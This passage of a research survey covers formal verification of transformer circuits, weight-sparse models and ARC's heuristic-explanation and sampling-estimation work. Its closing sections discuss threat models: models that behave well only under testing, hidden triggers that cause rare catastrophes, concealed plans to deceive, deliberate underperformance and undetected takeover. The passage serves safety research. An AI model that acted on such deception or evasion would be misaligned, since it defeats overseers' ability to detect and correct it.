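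Somani then replaced the attention in the circuits with programs and retrained the model around them. With ordinary training, the model could learn to get the right answer without using the program. When he tried to prevent this by switching off individual program heads during training, the mechanism moved to another head. He eventually switched the heads off together and one at a time, in both the full model and the circuit, and sometimes had to repeat this when a new path appeared. The final circuits contained no query-key products, and the solver verified all four properties for them too.

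### Near misses at full size

For the GPT-2-sized model, Somani first looked for circuits the model already had. He chose each circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on a fresh set. He never reused a test set after seeing its results, because his later choices might have been fitted to it.

The circuits agreed with the reference program on 247 of 256 fresh prompts in one test, 255 of 256 in another and 511 of 512 in a third. After bracket circuits had repeatedly failed on a single example, Somani changed his selection rule and registered the change in advance. The new rule ranked circuits by worst-case lead, largest first, and only then by number of edges. The quote circuit still missed one prompt under this rule.

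One bracket circuit was exact on its fresh prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it explains very little about how the model matches brackets.

A proof about every prompt allows no exceptions, so agreement on 511 of 512 prompts is still a failure, though it would count as a great success in most research on circuits. The failures also show that the changes to softmax, GELU and LayerNorm weren't enough. They made the model easier to write down for a solver, but they didn't make its way of closing quotations more compact.

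### Building a circuit to verify

Somani therefore stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one:

1. Select the attention heads that seem to carry out the task, and search for a short program that can stand in for their attention.
2. Install the program in those heads.
3. Retrain only the weights that determine what these heads copy from the selected tokens and how they pass it on. Freeze every other parameter, and record a digital fingerprint of each to show that it hasn't changed.
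4. Extract the circuit again and verify it.

The resulting circuit has three edges: from the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, to the first MLP layer; from that layer to the program head; and from the head to the scores.

Verification took 67 seconds for 1,280 prompts. For each prompt, the program's selection is fixed and every LeakyReLU has a known sign, so the circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. Combining the fixed weights took about 16 seconds and processing the prompts about 51. The solver had nothing left to search, so the comparisons took no measurable time.

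The circuit agreed with the program on all 1,280 prompts and passed every invariance check. Deleting any one of the three edges changed the decision on 640 prompts, exactly half, presumably because a broken circuit gives the same answer to every prompt. No change of up to 0.01 to the final vector altered any decision, and the limit for the most sensitive prompt was 0.015.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) also replace attention with programs, but they test the results instead of proving anything. For about $150, they had a language model write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models, the largest with three billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%.

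Hayes and colleagues choose the program whose attention pattern overlaps most with the real one. Somani uses overlap only as a diagnostic, since different patterns can lead to the same decision. He accepts a program only if the decisions match exactly. This criterion is stricter about decisions, but it allows a program to attend to quite different tokens from the head it replaces.

### A backup route

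When Somani switched off the program heads in the full model, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. The model must have another route from the opening mark to the answer that the verified circuit doesn't include.

This route around the program heads existed before the retraining, which changed only weights inside those heads. Those weights have no effect once the heads are off, so with the heads off, the model is exactly the same before and after retraining. This argument needs no solver, and it rules out the problem in the small model, where retraining could move the mechanism elsewhere.

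But the heads turn a wrong answer into a right one on at most 24 of the 1,280 prompts. This is consistent with the proof that every edge is necessary, because the proof concerns deleting edges from the circuit alone, where the rest of the model can't compensate. It doesn't show that the edges are necessary in the full model.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar effect in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Replacing the best-imitated heads with programs did no better than deleting them until they had replaced roughly a quarter of all heads. A program can seem to explain a head very well when deleting that head would hardly affect the model's performance.

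### What remains unproved

Somani doesn't claim to have verified GPT-2, or even the model he started from. The proof doesn't show that the original model closes quotations this way, since he tried and failed to find an exact small circuit in it. The three-edge circuit exists only because he installed a program and retrained the weights around it. The proof also doesn't show that the altered model works this way when all its other parts are active, as the backup route makes clear.

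It also guarantees nothing outside the 1,280 prompts, and the counterexample Somani recorded, mentioned in the first section, lies outside them. The 1,280 include the development prompts and the test prompts from the last round of the earlier search, so none of them can serve as a fresh test.

### Why not just run the prompts?

A computer can run a three-edge circuit on 1,280 prompts without a solver, and Somani concedes that this is enough to establish agreement. He replies that the solver has three advantages. It expresses "for every input" and "for some input" claims in one language, returns a counterexample when a claim fails, and can handle continuous changes such as those in the robustness property.

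Only the last of these properties, robustness, goes beyond what running the prompts could show. Apart from rounding errors, one could check the other three by running the circuit and its three damaged versions on each prompt, for a total of 5,120 runs. Robustness covers infinitely many vectors, but it requires a separate formula for each prompt, and the altered vectors needn't correspond to any real text. For these four properties, the proof adds exact arithmetic and a safety margin. Building a circuit this simple and stating precisely what it does was harder.

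A circuit this simple might allow a proof over far more prompts. If the program selects only the opening mark, the circuit's answer depends only on that mark and its position. The model reads at most 1,024 tokens, so there are only a few thousand cases to check. The proof would also have to establish for which texts the program selects the right mark, but this means analyzing a short program instead of a neural network. Somani hasn't done this, and the known counterexample shows that the program doesn't select the right mark for every text.

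### Sparse weights

Another way to get circuits small enough to check is to train the whole model differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

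They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Somani's circuit follows the same route, from the embedding through the first MLP layer and one head to the scores, but in the quote circuit training produced this route.

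Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict errors. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average and cause errors, and the full model did start to close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

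Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary, dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient, so they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In results they call preliminary, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, which made the dense model much more likely to produce the other mark.

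Sparsity makes circuits smaller but not exact. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on samples and write that full confidence requires a stricter test. Jacob Drori shows why in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). He replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories, then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. For the real task of choosing "he" or "she", it found a circuit of about 10 nodes.

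In another test, the model had to continue a sentence with the pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that mentioned one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they used the second method, which the full model could not have been relying on.

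A proof would not have helped here if it had covered only the sentences used for pruning, because both methods give the right answer on all of them. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Newer evidence also supports sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in these models have a recognisable function, which is not true of dense models.

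Somani has tried to connect the two lines of work. He trained small ReLU networks to imitate the quote and bracket behaviours of sparse circuits, then used a solver to compare each imitation with short programs. For brackets, he found a program that matched the imitation on the whole bounded domain. For quotes, a program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit's output was a single mark and the program's was a double one. This method can handle circuits that are too awkward to encode, but the proof is about the imitation, so it applies to the circuit only if someone has compared the two on every input in the domain.

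One can also restrict a model from the start, as with neural additive models for tabular data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes Transformer Programs, which constrain the model and its training so that the trained network can be converted into a discrete program.

### The case for formal methods

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its team shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks towards practical problems where it can measure progress. Leo Gao defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

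In an essay on this dispute, Somani proposes a different goal, being able to debug a model. That means finding the mechanism behind a fault, changing it in a predictable way, and certifying that the change does no damage elsewhere on a stated domain. He thinks interpretability needs formal methods for the last step. "This circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in D" is a claim about every input in D, so testing on samples can't establish it.

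He doesn't expect anyone to prove that a large model will never produce harmful output. He compares this to web browsers, where nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but programmers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely. He also accepts that a mechanism can have several correct explanations, as long as each one is exact on its domain.

The comparison is weakest where a model has redundant mechanisms. A browser's designers can force all traffic through one checked routine, but training doesn't organise a network that way. In the essay, Somani expects formal search to expose any route around a verified circuit. But in his GPT-2-scale experiment, the solver's input left out the rest of the model, and he found the backup route by switching heads off and running the prompts. Leaving out the rest might let the method work on ordinary models with softmax attention too.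 But certifying that a fix to one circuit removes a fault from the whole model would mean encoding the other routes as well, and they run through the parts that Somani left out because they are too hard to encode.

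## Estimates in place of proofs: the Alignment Research Center's approach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the nonprofit that funded the compact proofs for the four-number transformer. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC welcomed those proofs as a starting point but called guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

Its reason is that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, like the noise in the four-number transformer. A better bound would require proving that there is no harmful pattern, and a lack of pattern is often very hard to prove. One of ARC's examples is the belief that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, for which the usual argument is just that nothing seems to favour any digit.

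ARC wants to allow this kind of argument for neural networks. A heuristic explanation is a structured argument that yields a best estimate without a guarantee. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then the estimate changes. Interpretability researchers often reason like this already. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector, they conclude that the neuron helps the later detector. A proof would also have to rule out another neuron that cancels the signal, but researchers assume there isn't one unless they find it.

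### The presumption of independence

Suppose two quantities in a network, X and Y, have variances of 4 and 9, so their standard deviations are 2 and 3. The variance of their sum is

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the correlation between X and Y times both standard deviations.

| What we know | Method | Variance of X + Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two variances | Proof | Between 1 and 25 |
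| Only the two variances | Presume independence | 13 |
| The correlation is also known to be 0.5 | Revise the estimate | 19 |

The range from 1 to 25 is correct whatever the relation between X and Y. The estimate of 13 is exact only if they are uncorrelated, but it is a sensible guess when we know of no correlation, and we can easily correct it once we learn of one.

Small unnoticed correlations can add up to a large error. For 100 quantities that each have variance 1, an estimate that ignores correlations puts the variance of their sum at 100, but the true variance is 1,090 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

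*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) posed the problem of making such reasoning precise. According to Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about the paper, ARC hoped to use a formal theory to define when something strange is happening inside a network. Such a definition might warn of a model that has behaved well so far but is about to act against its users.

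### Surprise accounting

We can judge a compact proof by its length and by how tight its bound is. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation is better when its total surprise is lower.

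ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
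| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the 256 outputs total 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

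Each input enters one half unchanged and the other half negated. Further in, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. Together these are 15 coincidences of 1 bit each. This arrangement makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven coincidences complete the explanation. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, and one of the two must be TRUE.

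ARC built the circuit by generating the top half at random and adding a negated copy of it. Adding the copy fixed the same 23 yes-or-no choices that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to look for a better explanation. In general, ARC counts a behaviour as fully understood when the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour.

Here the best explanation is also a proof, but it needn't be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation would probably treat its output as random. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by gradually reducing total surprise. But as the third row of the table shows, noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduces surprise by only 0.08 bits, so a program that improves its explanation step by step could easily miss the pattern, even though the full explanation depends on it.

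ARC has also published a heuristic explanation of the four-number transformer, drafted by Gabriel Wu. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Unlike the cubic proof's bound of about 95%, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy. We know the estimates are close only because this model is small enough to run on every input.

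### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, if the method also receives a suitable short explanation of the particular network. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

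The method has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is that the method can't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on all of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method counts those 100 inputs as 1 and the rest as 0, unless there is an explanation of why the rest should also give 1. This rule is meant for models that might behave well only during testing.

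Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reach this goal for one kind of network. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs. The weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as in a network before training. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network from its weights, when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

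Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² steps, so the total is about n²/ε² steps.

The new method never runs the network. It uses cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal, and for a normal distribution they are all zero. The method works as follows:

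1. Choose the highest order K to track. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. To pass through a layer of weights, combine the cumulants according to the weights. This step adds no error.
3. To pass through the activation functions, write each one as a sum of simple polynomials suited to the unit's mean and variance (a Hermite expansion). Compute the new cumulants from the old ones, leaving out terms that should be small.
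4. Repeat this for each layer, and return the estimated averages of the outputs.

For example, if a unit in the first layer receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, this sum is normal with variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5, so the average of max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. The ReLU's output is never negative, so it isn't normal, and the method has to approximate from then on.

The approximation is good in wide networks because the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so terms that contain high powers of it hardly matter. But a unit's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once. For odd K, they also track one extra number, a sum of certain cumulants of the next order. Without these two adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced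 the error.

### What the theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove their result for networks whose depth L stays fixed while the width n grows, and whose activation functions are polynomials. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Up to constant factors, the method then reaches a mean squared error of ε² in

- n²/ε² steps, the same as sampling
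- n/ε² steps, if ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² and the program stores the cumulants in a more compact, factorized form.

The second version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, but the theorem doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the method to be faster than sampling. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

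The mean squared error is an average over random choices of the weights, so at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the theorem doesn't identify those networks. The theorem guarantees that an estimation method works well on average, whereas the compact proofs bounded the accuracy of one given model.

### Experiments and a contest

The experiments used ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At a width of 256, the factorized method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when K was 4.

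These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to unoptimised code.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so this bound depends on depth relative to width. A contest that ARC ran with the company AIcrowd in 2026 gives some support for this. In the first phase, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's method with K = 3 fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32.

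For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, who ranked about tenth, found that tracking cumulants now beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which combines error and computation. 504aldo directed the work, but Claude wrote all the code. Treating part of the fourth-order cumulants as proportional to the covariances halved the error. 504aldo fitted the proportions to eight example networks and doesn't know why the approximation works.

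### Trained networks and real data

Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling for random networks as the depth grows without limit, or for a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks towards zero. They also leave open the cases of networks with other weight distributions, networks with trained or adversarially chosen weights, and inputs whose distribution is known only through samples.

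Training is the most important of these cases. Tracking low-order cumulants works for random weights because the higher-order ones hardly matter. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation after each training step.

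Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of them trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one that ARC analyses takes two numbers, has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC explains its accuracy with a total surprise of about 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of selection that training applied. ARC more or less understands a model with 32 parameters. Despite much work on a 432-parameter model that is right 95.3% of the time, ARC can't yet estimate that accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling.

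Someone could also hide a network's structure on purpose. A network is a kind of program, and most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only its outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, accepts that analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

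The overview also considers real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Analysing a network can't reveal how often people ask for homework help, so ARC would learn this from samples. The overview argues that this is safe because nobody has optimised the data to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good. ARC would use the samples only to describe the inputs, and would still estimate what the model does with them from its weights.

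### Rare and adversarial inputs

An estimate without a guarantee could fail where people most need it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC uses this example to show the value of understanding structure. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

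But suppose that one input in a billion contains a hidden trigger that causes all three events. The true probability that they happen together is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, so presuming independence would make the model seem far safer than it is. Three million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger, and the three separate probabilities would look almost the same as before.

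ARC has some evidence that its methods can handle rare events that nobody deliberately built in. In random networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3. With the same amount of computation as their method, sampling could use 5,695 inputs. Once a probability is below about 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. The new method's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

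For planted or learned triggers, ARC relies on the idea that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. The overview says that an estimate based on a false assumption of independence "could have terrible performance". Its example is counting how many of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, where a simple estimate treats each number as a separate coin toss. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the even and odd cases balance about as closely as coin tosses would. Where such an assumption fails, ARC expects that someone could find the reason and add it to the explanation.

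This reply depends on finding the reason in time. The trigger can be explained, but the estimate stays at 10⁻¹⁸ until the explanation of the model includes the trigger. ARC hopes to build explanations during training, using about as much computation as training does, but it has no method that does this for realistic networks.

A false explanation is also riskier here than in the proofs about group multiplication, where it could only weaken the bound. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check the explanation, because it argues that some true facts about a network have no short proof. For example, suppose a training program tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high average output. An observer of the training could report this, but the estimator would have to rely on the report without being able to verify it. Any guarantee would therefore apply to the whole procedure,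 averaged over the randomness in training, and not to one particular model.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem that a model's plans to deceive people may not affect its performance in training. An explanation of that performance could then leave out the plans, but a program that also explained every irrelevant detail would have far too much to do.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks that a good explanation would reveal such plans indirectly. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The estimator would output a lower probability of winning in those games, though it would never output that the program isn't trying. Similarly, someone could ask how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. Christiano acknowledges that this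 fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would notice.

He describes ARC's approach as two bets. He thinks that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
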